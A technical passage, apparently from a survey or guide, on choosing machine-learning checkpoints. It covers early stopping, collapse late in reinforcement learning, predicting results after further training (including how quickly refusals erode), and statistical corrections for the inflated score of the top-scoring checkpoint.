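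Averages can also hide differences between configurations. With the full validation set, the accuracy rule beat the last checkpoint in nine configurations and did worse in ten. Some of these differences may be real, so the rule could help a developer in some settings and hurt in others. Most configurations had only three runs, which is too few to tell which settings those are.

The training set-up probably favoured the last checkpoint. The runs were short, with 249 to 756 training steps on roughly 2,700 examples, so the models had limited time to get worse. The learning rate also fell steadily towards zero. A high learning rate makes the weights fluctuate, and lowering it lets them settle, which gives the last checkpoint an advantage over earlier ones.

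*Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can train other models, gives an example of how large this advantage can be. In the run managed by Claude Opus 5.5, the final reduction of the learning rate raised the score on the agent's development evaluation by 6.8 points. This is only one run, but it suggests that developers should be careful when comparing a checkpoint from the middle of such a schedule with one from its end, because the earlier checkpoint might have caught up after the same final reduction.

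### Stopping a run early

With early stopping, the developer scores the model at regular points during training, ends the run when the score stops improving, and keeps the checkpoint with the best score. Most versions have a setting called patience, which is the number of evaluations in a row without a new best score that will end the run.

A developer who uses a benchmark score both to choose a checkpoint and to decide when to stop training may choose the wrong checkpoint from those already saved, or stop before a better one exists. Choosing after the run is complete avoids stopping too early, but the developer has to pay for the full run.

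Noise makes premature stopping quite likely. In the ten-checkpoint example, the difference between two sibling checkpoints' scores on the same 500 items has a standard error of 1.45 points. If true accuracy rises by 0.3 points from each evaluation to the next, the next score will still be lower than the current one 42% of the time. The next three scores will all be lower than the current one about 12% of the time, so even a patience of three evaluations will often end a long run while the model is still improving.

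The best measure for choosing a checkpoint may be a poor one for deciding when to stop training. Accuracy can stay flat for several evaluations while the model assigns more probability to correct answers, and a patience rule counts this as a lack of progress. Loss reflects such changes sooner, but it may later rise while the model's own answers are still improving. In the mathematics runs above, the loss rule chose checkpoints that were 0.70 points worse than the last one. If the developer had stopped each run soon after its lowest loss, training would often have ended before producing the better checkpoints.

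Early stopping also interferes with the learning rate schedule. A run planned for 1,000 steps still has a fairly high learning rate at step 400. A developer who stops there should train a little longer while lowering the rate, then score the result before concluding that further training wouldn't help. If the run is short, finishing it is usually simpler.

### When reinforcement learning makes the last checkpoint worse

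Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so a bad pattern can grow stronger as training continues. Once the model answers one way more often than others, the alternatives start to disappear from the training data.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) describe an abrupt version of this failure in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They trained models from the Qwen and Phi families with automatically checked rewards, using five common training recipes. Accuracy on problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, improved for a while and eventually collapsed under all five. Two of the recipes penalized the model for moving too far from the original, but this did not prevent the collapse.

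Huang and colleagues argue that training pushes each problem's probability towards a single solution strategy, and that a model needs several strategies to remain accurate across problems. They propose a warning signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index, which compares how different answers to the same question would change the model's output scores. If vᵢ is the direction of change for answer i, the index is

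|sum of vᵢ|² / sum of |vᵢ|²

The index is about 1 when the directions are unrelated and equals the number of answers when they are identical. In the run shown, which used GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several answers to each question, the index crossed its alarm threshold of 1.013 early in training, well before accuracy fell. A developer can respond to such an early alarm by saving and testing checkpoints more often, but the alarm doesn't identify which one to keep.

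Huang and colleagues expect an occasional run to avoid collapse, and their training method, which keeps several strategies in use, remained stable in their experiments. Some long runs stagnate without getting worse. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how a model's answers can become too uniform early in training, leaving it little to learn from. The last checkpoint is then no better than an earlier one, but a developer loses little by keeping it.

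In three recent projects, performance fell sharply late in training:

- In *Autorubric* (2026), which trained a model on scores from a grading rubric, the average score on 81 validation prompts peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and was down to 0.629 by step 45. The training score fell too, so an unlucky set of validation prompts is unlikely to be the explanation.
- *BuggyMLE* (2026) trained models to repair faulty machine learning code. In the run with only hard tasks, performance collapsed late in training, and the researchers used the checkpoint from step 400, before the collapse.
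- *BiGym 2.0* (2026) reports a larger fall outside language models. With one training method, robots learning to close a dishwasher reached a success rate of 97.0% at their best checkpoints, on average, and finished at 27.2%.

Luck explains part of the fall in the dishwasher result, because the researchers picked each peak from about 20 checkpoints, each tested with 100 attempts. But if all 20 checkpoints were equally good, luck would raise the best score by at most about 9 points on average, so nearly all of the fall must be real. *BiGym 2.0* uses the average of the last five checkpoints as its main score because the researchers fixed that rule in advance. The rule makes sense for comparing training methods, but a developer who needs a working robot should go back to a checkpoint from before the fall.

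### Scores do not always help in shorter runs

A validation score is not necessarily worth using to choose a checkpoint from a reinforcement learning run. For *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained three models of up to 1 billion parameters for 1,000 steps each, with three seeds and ten checkpoints per run. They trained on three mathematics datasets and tested the chosen checkpoints on four other benchmarks. The table averages their published results over the three models and four benchmarks.

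| Training data | Last checkpoint | Highest validation reward | Highest training reward | Reward on uncertain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 18.5% | 18.4% | 18.0% | 19.2% |
| DeepScaleR (competition problems) | 19.3% | 18.2% | 18.8% | 20.8% |
| GSM-symbolic (variations on GSM8K) | 18.4% | 18.8% | 18.5% | 19.6% |

As in the supervised fine-tuning study, choosing a checkpoint by validation reward did no better overall than keeping the last one. The validation questions came from the same kind of data as the training questions, while the four benchmarks covered other problems. With DeepScaleR, choosing by validation reward never picked the best checkpoint for any of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

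The last column shows the method Nguyen and colleagues propose. It uses the training log, so it needs no extra evaluation. For each checkpoint, they take the questions from the preceding 100 training steps, keep the few percent where the model gave its own answers the lowest probability, and average the rewards on those.

The evidence for the method's lead of 0.7 to 1.5 points over the last checkpoint is weak, although a lead of that size would be useful. The researchers used results on MATH-500, one of their four test benchmarks, to choose the percentage of questions to keep. About nine-tenths of the lead on the other three comes from AMC 2023, which has only 50 problems. The method needs testing on larger models and longer runs before a developer relies on it.

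Very small validation sets are also common. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes two released models, taken from steps 690 and 590 of their reinforcement learning runs. Each had the highest score in its run on a quick 19-item benchmark, where scores ranged from 14 to 19. A checkpoint that passes 90% of such items in the long run has a 14% chance of passing all 19, so a single perfect score is weak evidence of quality. Each run also had several consecutive checkpoints that passed at least 18 items, which is stronger evidence because luck is less likely to produce several high scores in a row.

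### When to keep the last checkpoint

After a short supervised fine-tuning run with a completed learning rate schedule, a developer should keep the last checkpoint by default. Another checkpoint should replace it only if its lead is large enough to outweigh the last checkpoint's usual advantage. Let a be that advantage, meaning how much better the last checkpoint has been than the others, on average, in the developer's earlier runs. With h² as the reliability ratio, the other checkpoint should lead by more than

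a × (1 − h²) / h²

This follows from shrinking each score towards the average of its own group, with the last checkpoint's group average higher by a. Suppose a is 0.5 points and the other assumptions are those of the ten-checkpoint example:

| Validation items | Lead needed to replace the last checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 points |
| 500 | 0.5 points |
| 2,000 | 0.1 points |

With 100 items or fewer, the developer will rarely have a good reason to switch. With 2,000, the checkpoint with the highest score is nearly always the best choice. A lead above the threshold justifies a switch, but it doesn't prove that the new checkpoint is better. The developer should test both checkpoints on fresh items before reporting the lead as a gain.

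Developers should evaluate long reinforcement learning runs regularly from the start and save checkpoints they can go back to. They should look for a drop in scores that lasts over several evaluations. In the ten-checkpoint example, the difference between the average scores of two groups of three checkpoints has a standard error of about 0.8 points. If the last three checkpoints average 3 points less than an earlier group of neighbouring checkpoints, the drop is unlikely to be luck, and the developer should choose from the earlier group. A checkpoint in the middle of a good stretch is a safer choice than an isolated peak. Another option is to merge the weights of neighbouring checkpoints from that stretch.

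Before going back to an earlier checkpoint, the developer should read some of the failed answers. Long answers can run into a length limit and score zero even if the reasoning is sound. In one run in *Singularity-Bench*, the limit cut off 78% of the answers to a set of competition problems. If the main change in the last checkpoint is that it writes longer answers, retesting with a higher limit may restore its lead.

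The developer should choose the selection rule before looking at the final test and apply it to every run being compared. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), on agents that work in a computer terminal, does this by choosing each method's checkpoint on validation tasks and keeping the main benchmark for the final scores. This means a method that deteriorates late in training is judged at its best validated checkpoint, so the researchers examine stability separately in the full training curves. The rule should also select one checkpoint for all benchmarks. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* tested choosing the best checkpoint for each benchmark separately. The average score rose by another 0.52 points, but it combined results from up to three different models, and a developer can release only one.

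## Choosing a checkpoint that will be trained further

A developer who plans to train a checkpoint further cares about how good the model will be after the next stage. Even if two related checkpoints have equal scores today, the same training may improve one much more than the other, or damage it much less. A higher score can even be a bad sign if the training that produced it left the model with little variety in its answers.

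### How equal scores can hide different responses

Reinforcement learning gives the simplest example. GRPO compares a group of answers to each question, so if all of them are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, give the size of this learning signal. With answers marked right or wrong, the variance within a group is on average

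p(1 − p)(g − 1) / g

where p is the chance of a right answer and g is the number of answers in the group. The variance is largest when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1.

Suppose checkpoints X and Y both score 50% on the training questions. X has a 50% chance of solving each question, while Y always solves the same half and never solves the rest.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
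| Groups of eight with both right and wrong answers | 99% | 0% |
| Questions solved at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) | 99.6% | 50% |

GRPO can improve X on nearly every question but can't improve Y at all. This kind of training depends on random variation between repeated answers, which a developer tries to average away when measuring a score.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) reports two RL runs on looped language models, which pass text through the same layers several times. The first run, on school mathematics, started from a checkpoint that solved about 30% of its practice attempts and raised accuracy from 35.3% to 47.3%. The second, on harder mathematics, started from a checkpoint that already solved about 77% of its attempts, and accuracy went from 55.7% to 55.2%. Because the tasks differed, the starting success rate may not be the only cause of the different results. But many groups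 of attempts in the second run had nearly uniform results. If every question had a 77% success rate, only about 12% of groups of eight would be uniform, so success rates probably differed a lot between questions, as with checkpoint Y.

A different mechanism determines how much a model forgets. Training for a new skill moves the weights, which can damage older skills. If the weights are at a low point of the loss for an old skill, moving them a small distance d raises that loss by about

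½cd²

where c is the curvature, meaning how steeply the loss rises on either side of the low point. Two checkpoints can have the same loss now, but if c is four times as large for one of them, the same movement does four times the damage.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* tested methods that steer pretraining towards flatter regions, where c is small. The methods reduced forgetting by up to 80% in models with 20 million to 150 million parameters. Adding a short stage of this pretraining to a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model reduced forgetting by 31% when the model was later trained on mathematics. These results support the mechanism, but the researchers changed how the models were trained and did not use curvature to choose among finished checkpoints.

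### Refusals that wear off at different rates

The six branches that Lu and colleagues trained, which differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, show how far siblings with matching scores can diverge on a behaviour that the next stage doesn't reward. Lu and colleagues measured refusal erosion:

erosion = share of harmful requests refused after SFT − share refused after the next stage

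The main comparison is between a branch that ended pretraining on ordinary web text and one that ended it on safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those replies. Both branches then went through the same SFT, followed by one of two further stages. One was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The other used GRPO to teach the model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

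| | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal lost under DPO | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| Refusal lost under GRPO | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |
| Accuracy on the arithmetic task after GRPO | 59.4% | 58.7% |

A developer who looked only at the arithmetic task would have considered the branches equally good before and after RL. The safety branch refused no more than the web branch after SFT, so the difference doesn't come from a higher starting point.

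The order of the data also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same data, safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, DPO lowered refusal by 21 points when the safety text came last and by 36 when it came first.

The effect shrinks as the final 500 million tokens become smaller relative to earlier training. The safety branch's advantage under DPO was 9.1 points when those tokens equalled about 1% of earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1% and 0.5 points at 0.0125%. The 3.0-point figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds. A developer with a model trained on trillions of tokens therefore has less reason to worry about a small difference in the final data, though the experiments used only models of about 1 billion parameters.

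The safety branch kept more refusals, but it also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on capability. Before choosing between such branches, a developer has to decide how much each outcome matters, then measure all of them after the next training stage.

### When more fine-tuning makes a worse start for reinforcement learning

Several studies have found that the SFT checkpoint with the best score can be a poor starting point for RL. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, warned that high SFT scores may not lead to better results after RL. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, found that after identical RL, models that started from stronger SFT checkpoints can score well below those that started from weaker ones. They attribute this to SFT often using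 answers from another source, while in RL the model learns from its own.

Aphale and Liu directly tested how the amount of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before RL affects the result. They fine-tuned two coding models for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data, with three seeds, and ran GRPO, an RL method, from checkpoints along the way. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the best pass@10 reached during RL fell steadily from 0.806 for the least trained starting checkpoint to 0.481 for the most trained. Checkpoints with higher first-attempt accuracy before RL tended to do worse after it. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, RL narrowed the differences between checkpoints but did not reverse their order, so a developer can't assume that less SFT is better.

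Aphale and Liu attribute the reversal to entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

entropy = −sum of p log p

The entropy of a model's next-token probabilities is zero if the model always gives one token a probability of 1. When entropy is very low, repeated answers to a question are nearly identical, so GRPO, which trains the model on differences in reward between those answers, has little to work with. A developer can measure entropy using only the token probabilities from a sample of the model's answers. A late SFT checkpoint with much lower entropy than the other checkpoints may be a poor starting point for GRPO.

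*SignalReasoner* (2026) reports the same problem with a 3-billion-parameter model for mathematics about wireless signals. SFT training loss fell from about 0.75 to 0.36, but RL from the final checkpoint gave noticeably lower accuracy than RL from an earlier one, so later RL runs started from an intermediate checkpoint. Keeping the last checkpoint is a reasonable default after a short SFT run if the model won't be trained further, but a much weaker one if RL comes next.

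A developer still has reason to use SFT. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found no statistically significant correlation between accuracy after SFT and accuracy after GRPO, but every form of SFT it tested did better than none. Even SFT on eight examples with the right format but corrupted reasoning led to 69.3% accuracy after GRPO, compared with 35.0% for GRPO alone. A small amount of SFT may be enough to teach the format that RL needs, and beyond that point the SFT score may be a poor predictor of accuracy after RL.

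Success over many attempts is often a better guide. *TailSFT* (Kang et al., 2026) found that the loss on examples kept out of SFT and pass@k with a large k were stronger predictors of performance after RL. In November 2026, researchers training robot policies similarly reported that success within many attempts predicted later gains better than success on the first. Pass@k separates checkpoints X and Y above, which have the same average score. But it requires k answers per question, and it can't distinguish a question that the model solves once in k attempts from one that it solves every time, so developers should also look at the success rate on each question.

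### Predicting fine-tuning results for 50 variants

Choosing a pretraining checkpoint for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the same problem one stage earlier. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) further trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in 50 different ways, varying the training objective, data mixture and filtering. They then fine-tuned the variants on three kinds of task and tested which scores from before fine-tuning could predict the better of two variants. The 50 variants make 1,225 pairs.

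The usual score for a pretrained model is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Zeng and colleagues compared it with two alternatives. One is perplexity when the model fills in missing stretches of text. The other is accuracy on questions that come with retrieved documents, with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Score used to pick the better of two variants | Commonsense questions | Questions with documents | Questions from memory |
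|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Accuracy with five examples and documents | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Choosing variants by ordinary perplexity was less accurate than random guessing. Always choosing the variant with the worse perplexity would have been right in about two-thirds of the commonsense comparisons.

That reversal probably occurred because some variants were trained to fill in missing text, which can make a model worse at ordinary next-token prediction without making it harder to fine-tune. Perplexity may work better among checkpoints from a single run, since they share a training objective. Still, the result shows that a score which improves reliably with model size can fail to predict fine-tuned performance among models of the same size, even apart from the usual weakening of correlations over a narrower range.

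Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine five scores. For each pair of variants and each score, the classifier receives both values, their difference and their product, 20 numbers in all. They trained it on pairs among 30 variants, used it to predict the winners of pairs among the other 20, and repeated this with 20 random splits. It was right for 75%, 73% and 75% of pairs on the three kinds of task. On the commonsense task, its error rate was 25%, compared with 69% for ordinary perplexity.

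The classifier's accuracy depends on how much two variants differ after fine-tuning, which matters for siblings. On the fifth of pairs with the smallest differences, it did little better than chance, while on the fifth with the largest it was right about 90% of the time. This makes it more useful for discarding weak candidates than for choosing between strong ones. The best variant was always among the classifier's top seven or eight, so a developer could fine-tune only those. But someone must first fine-tune the 30 variants used to train the classifier. A classifier trained on one kind of task worked nearly as well on the others, which would let a developer reuse some of that work.

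### Measuring the weights around a checkpoint

Other methods examine what happens when the weights change slightly. If many nearby settings of the weights do well on the next task, further training should find one of them more easily. Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, turn this idea into a score called downstream free energy. In simplified form, it is

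F = −log ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

Here w is a setting of the weights near the checkpoint, L(w) is its average loss on the next task, n is the number of training examples for that task, and φ(w) is a weighting that says how much each setting counts. The integral adds up the good settings in the neighbourhood, so a lower F means that there are more of them. When n is large, F is approximately

nL(w*) + λ log n

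where w* is the best setting nearby and λ measures complexity. λ is smaller when the low-loss region around w* is broader.

If two checkpoints have the same best nearby loss on 10,000 examples, but λ is 40 for the first and 50 for the second, the second's free energy is higher by 10 × log 10,000, or about 92. This puts it at the same disadvantage as an extra 0.009 of loss per example.

Computing the free energy F directly requires data from the next task, so Munn and Wei use a version based on pretraining data. A developer can then rank checkpoints without knowing the next task, but the ranking is the same for every task, even though one checkpoint may be better for coding and another for conversation. The free energy can also differ between two models that behave identically. In some networks, a developer can multiply the weights in one layer and divide those in the next by the same number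 without changing any output, but the free energy may change.

Munn and Wei found that models with lower free energy tended to fine-tune better. Their experiments compared related models, image classifiers trained with different settings such as learning rates. These results don't show whether the method could rank sibling checkpoints of a large language model, where estimating free energy also takes far more compute.

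Solution density is easier to compute. *Neural Thickets* (2026) defines it as the probability that a small random change to the weights raises the score by at least m:

δ(m) = P(score after the change ≥ current score + m)

A developer can estimate a checkpoint's density, δ(m), by adding random noise to the weights of many copies and measuring the share whose scores improve by at least m points. If 30 of 1,000 copies gain at least 5 points, δ(5) is 3%. Among the Qwen2.5 models in *Neural Thickets*, larger models had a higher density. This may not help a developer choose between checkpoints of the same size, because the comparison was between models of different sizes. Random noise also differs from a training step, which changes the weights in a direction chosen to improve the training objective.

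*Good Pretraining, Bad SFT* (2026), a paper on checkpoint quality in a 30-billion-parameter training pipeline, uses "solution density" to mean how well performance survives small changes to the weights. The term can also mean how many better weight settings lie nearby, and the two meanings can rank checkpoints differently. A checkpoint in a broad flat region may withstand almost any small change yet have few better settings nearby. Surviving changes is what matters to a developer worried about forgetting, while nearby improvements matter more to one who wants to add a skill.

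Benchmark noise can inflate the density when m is small. With the 1.45-point standard error from the ten-checkpoint example, about a quarter of copies that are no better than the original would appear to gain at least 1 point. The developer should choose an m several times the standard error, or use new items to retest the copies that seem to improve.

### Scoring solutions the model can't yet write

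A pretrained model may solve almost no coding tasks on its own. A developer can still compare checkpoints by the probability they give to a solution from an expert or a stronger model, measured in bits per byte:

BPB = −(1/B) × sum of log₂ p

where p is the probability of each scored token, given everything before it, and B is the length of the scored text in bytes. Lower is better. Ordinary loss averages over all tokens, many of which are routine, such as repeated variable names. A token-level proxy can score only the tokens where the solution could go wrong. Work from May 2026 on proxies over expert solutions reported a rank correlation of 0.81 with later performance, compared with 0.36 for loss.

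*Before They Can Solve* (2026) applies this approach to coding agents with three probes. One measures bits per byte on the decisive actions in recorded solutions. Another uses multiple-choice questions about patches (proposed code changes). The third starts the model partway through a recorded solution and gives it 32 attempts. To test the probes under equal conditions, the researchers gave three base models the same SFT on 16.8 billion tokens and measured how well they fixed software bugs on SWE-bench Verified.

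| Base model | Bits per byte on decisive actions | Patch questions | Success in 32 attempts from a partial solution | SWE-bench Verified after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.149 | 33.4 | 13.1 | 28.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.100 | 34.4 | 34.6 | 53.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.092 | 36.2 | 46.9 | 61.2 |

All three probes ranked the models correctly, but a probe with no predictive value would do so one time in six. These models also ended 8 to 33 points apart, a much wider gap than between most checkpoints from one run. The larger comparisons in *Before They Can Solve* use released models from different laboratories, each with its own later training. The probes therefore look promising for choosing a base model, but they have not yet been shown to work for choosing among checkpoints from the same run.

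Like validation loss, scores based on expert solutions can penalize a checkpoint that would solve the task differently from the experts. Scoring against several different solutions to each task reduces this risk.

### Training every candidate before the test

The most direct method is to train each candidate briefly and then test it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) examined this on 24 benchmarks and 61 models. Every model received the same benchmark-specific fine-tuning before each test, which reduces the advantage of models already trained on similar questions. The model rankings were then much more consistent across benchmarks.

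That agreement is encouraging, but the ranking might not predict performance after a different kind of training, such as a long RL run. The 61 models were also separate releases of many sizes, not checkpoints from one run. Fine-tuning every candidate for all 24 benchmarks would be expensive, so a developer would usually train each candidate once on a small sample of the actual next training stage.

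*No Second Run* (2026) describes developers who, while pretraining a 30-billion-parameter model, repeatedly gave checkpoints a very small round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and judged them by the results. Performance after fine-tuning kept improving while the base model's scores appeared to stagnate. A developer who watched only the base scores might have stopped the run too early.

The developers in *No Second Run* also estimate what a checkpoint is capable of by taking its best result across several training and testing protocols:

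estimated ceiling = highest score across the protocols

Taking each checkpoint's best score across several training protocols prevents one unsuitable set-up from making a good checkpoint look bad. It also introduces a small winner's curse, so a developer should use the same number of protocols for every candidate.

A trial of the next training stage has to use data like the data that stage will use. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints on two different conversation datasets and found that longer pretraining made a model's behaviour after fine-tuning more sensitive to the choice of dataset. When the dataset was the same, the later checkpoints produced chat models about as good as the one from the final checkpoint. A trial on public data could therefore mislead a developer whose real data are different,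 and choosing among late checkpoints may bring little benefit.

### What the methods cost and where they have worked

| Method | Work for each candidate | Models in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte on expert solutions | One pass over recorded text | Mostly releases from different laboratories |
| Classifier over five scores | Five cheap tests, plus fine-tuning results from earlier variants | 50 variants of one model |
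| Pass@k | k answers to each question | SFT models before RL |
| Free energy | Loss at many nearby weight settings | Related image classifiers |
| Solution density | A benchmark run for every altered copy | Released models of different sizes |
| Train-before-test | One fine-tuning run per benchmark | 61 released models |
| Small version of the next stage | One short training run and a test | Checkpoints of one 30-billion-parameter run |

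The methods that use the least compute have mostly worked on models that differ more than sibling checkpoints do. A short training run takes more compute than scoring recorded text, but it can still take a tiny fraction of the compute used in pretraining. In *No Second Run*, the released base model received a light SFT on 6 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the 11.8 trillion used in pretraining. RL is harder to test in a short run because the model has to write many answers at every step, and because a short run can miss a collapse that comes late in a long one.

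### Shortlist, try out, then choose

A developer can combine a cheap score with a short trial.

1. Score every candidate cheaply. Before SFT, use bits per byte on expert solutions or accuracy with examples in the prompt. Before RL, use pass@k, and check the entropy and the share of questions with mixed results.
2. Keep about four candidates. Include one from earlier in the run, in case the later ones have trained too long, and avoid filling the list with immediate neighbours.
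3. Train each one on a small sample of the next stage's data, with the same settings and number of steps. If the real stage will lower its learning rate at the end, the trial should do so too.
4. Test the trained candidates on the target skill and on behaviours that the next stage might damage, such as refusals. Choose the starting checkpoint by these results, then run the full stage from it.

The ten-checkpoint example shows how much the trial could add. Suppose the target is now performance after the full next stage, again with a standard deviation of 1 point across checkpoints. The measured benchmark score correlates with the target at about 0.35, which is the original 0.5 reduced by measurement noise. Suppose also that the trial result correlates with the target at 0.8, and that the errors of the benchmark and the trial are unrelated. The table gives the expected gain over a random choice,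 in points. The last two columns give the gain if the benchmark is useless or misleading for this purpose.

| Candidates given a trial | Benchmark correlation 0.35 | Benchmark correlation 0 | Benchmark correlation −0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (take the top scorer) | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Top two | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Top four | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| All ten | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the benchmark is useful, trying four of ten candidates gives most of the benefit of trying them all. If each trial costs 5% as much as the full stage, four trials add 20% to its cost and ten add 50%. If the benchmark ranks candidates backwards, as first-attempt accuracy did in Aphale and Liu's Qwen runs, four trials still turn an expected loss into a gain. A developer who suspects a backwards ranking should try all ten or pick the four without using the benchmark.

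A correlation of 0.8 is hard to reach. With 500 test items, noise alone would limit the correlation to about 0.71, even if the trial perfectly reproduced the full stage. With 2,000 items, it would reach 0.8 if true performance after the trial had a correlation of 0.9 with true performance after the full stage. Random seeds also add noise, so when the two best candidates are close, running a second trial of each with a new seed may help more than adding test items.

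## Correcting the chosen checkpoint's score

In the ten-checkpoint example, the top scorer typically gets 72.2% on the benchmark, but its true accuracy is about 71.1%. A developer who has picked it may still need an accurate figure, for instance to decide whether the checkpoint is good enough to release. The developer can test the checkpoint on new items, shrink its score toward the average of the ten, or resample the old items to estimate how much of the score is luck. These methods correct the benchmark score but don't make the benchmark a better predictor of deployment success.

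The size of the correction depends on whether the developer wants to estimate the true accuracy of the chosen checkpoint or of the best one available. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes these two kinds of overstatement in experiments that test several options and keep the highest scorer. The best of the ten checkpoints has a true accuracy of about 71.5% on average. The score of 72.2% is 1.1 points too high for the chosen checkpoint, but only 0.6 points too high for the best one. The half-point difference is the regret, the accuracy the developer loses on average by sometimes choosing the wrong checkpoint. A developer releasing the chosen checkpoint needs the 1.1-point correction.

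### Scoring on a fresh test set

1. Set some items aside before comparing any checkpoints.
2. Choose a checkpoint using only the selection set.
3. Run the chosen checkpoint on the fresh items and report that score with its standard error.
4. Keep the choice whatever the result. A developer who switches to another checkpoint because of the fresh score has turned the fresh set into a second selection set.

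The fresh score is right on average, without any assumptions about how the checkpoints differ. Its main drawback is that it needs many new items. With 500 fresh items, the standard error is 2.05 points, larger than the 1.1-point overstatement the developer wanted to remove.

A developer with no new items can split the old ones, choosing the checkpoint on 250 and scoring it on the other 250. But a smaller selection set leads to worse choices. The reliability ratio h² falls from 0.5 to 0.33, and the expected gain in deployment success falls from 0.54 to 0.44 points. The score from the other 250 items also has a standard error of 2.9 points.

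Cross-fitting wastes less data. The developer chooses a checkpoint on the first half of the items and scores it on the second, repeats this with the halves swapped, and averages the two scores. Because the sibling checkpoints are so similar, the developer will often choose a different one on each half. The average then estimates how well the selection rule does with 250 items, which only approximates the accuracy of the checkpoint chosen on all 500.

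### Shrinking the score toward the group average

1. Calculate the average and the variance of the ten measured scores.
2. Estimate the variance due to noise, counting only the noise that differs between checkpoints.
3. Calculate h² as 1 minus the noise variance divided by the measured variance. If the result is negative, use zero.
4. Multiply the chosen checkpoint's lead over the average by h² and add the result to the average.

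If the checkpoints average 70% and h² is 0.5, a measured lead of 2.2 points over that average shrinks to 1.1 points, so the corrected score is 71.1%. The correction requires no new benchmark items and almost no computing.

A developer can easily get the second step wrong by using the full standard error of 2.05 points instead of the roughly 1 point of it that differs between sibling checkpoints. The estimated noise would then exceed the total variation in the scores, so the developer would set h² to zero and conclude that the checkpoints were all equally good.

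Ten scores also give only a rough estimate of h². If the true value is 0.5, estimates from ten checkpoints usually fall between 0 and about 0.76. Data from earlier runs of the same kind can make the estimate steadier.

Shrinking every lead by the same share works badly when one checkpoint really is far better than the rest. Mudd and colleagues, who developed their method for product experiments at Meta, shrink large effects by a smaller share. If x is the measured lead, e² the noise variance and s² the usual variance of true effects, their method subtracts

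4e²x / (x² + s² + 4e²)

With both variances at 1, as in the ten-checkpoint example, the two kinds of shrinkage compare as follows:

| Measured lead | After shrinking by half | After the method of Mudd and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 points | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2.2 points | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 5.0 points | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 10.0 points | 5.0 | 9.6 |

The method suits a developer whose training runs occasionally produce an outstanding checkpoint, but it would also barely reduce a 10-point lead caused by a grading error.

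A properly shrunk score needs no further correction for being the highest. Mudd and colleagues note an exception when someone tests the same change several times and keeps only the successful experiments. The equivalent here is rerunning the benchmark on one checkpoint and reporting only the best run. Averaging all the runs removes that bias, but shrinking the score toward those of the other checkpoints doesn't.

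### Resampling the items

The bootstrap treats the 500 items as if they were the whole supply of possible questions. It draws many random tests from them and measures how much the winner of each test benefits from luck. Xu and colleagues use a version called the m-out-of-N bootstrap, where N is the number of items and m is a smaller number:

1. Make a table with one row per item and one column per checkpoint.
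2. Draw m rows at random, allowing repeats. Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, or 268 rows for 500 items. Drawing whole rows preserves the luck that checkpoints share.
3. Find the top scorer on the drawn rows, and subtract its score on all N items from its score on the drawn rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because shorter tests are noisier, and subtract the result from the winner's score.

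The ordinary bootstrap, which draws N rows each time, fails when checkpoints are tied. If two checkpoints are equally good and the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.45 points, luck will separate them by about 1.2 points on average. The bootstrap treats this gap as a real difference, so the leader scores highest in too many of the random tests and the estimated overstatement is too small. Adding items doesn't solve this, because the accidental gap and the noise shrink at the same rate.

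Drawing fewer rows makes each random test noisier while the accidental gap stays the same size, so the two checkpoints compete on more equal terms. For two equally good checkpoints and normally distributed noise, the average share of the overstatement that the method finds depends on m as follows:

| Rows drawn from 500 | Share of the overstatement found |
|---|---|
| 500 (ordinary bootstrap) | 71% |
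| 268 | 81% |
| 41 | 96% |

A small m makes the correction too large when the leader really is better. Xu and colleagues simulated two models 10 points apart, where the winner's score is too high by less than 0.01 points on average. The correction subtracted 0.18 points when m was 268 rows and 0.82 points when m was 41. They recommend the larger m as a compromise.

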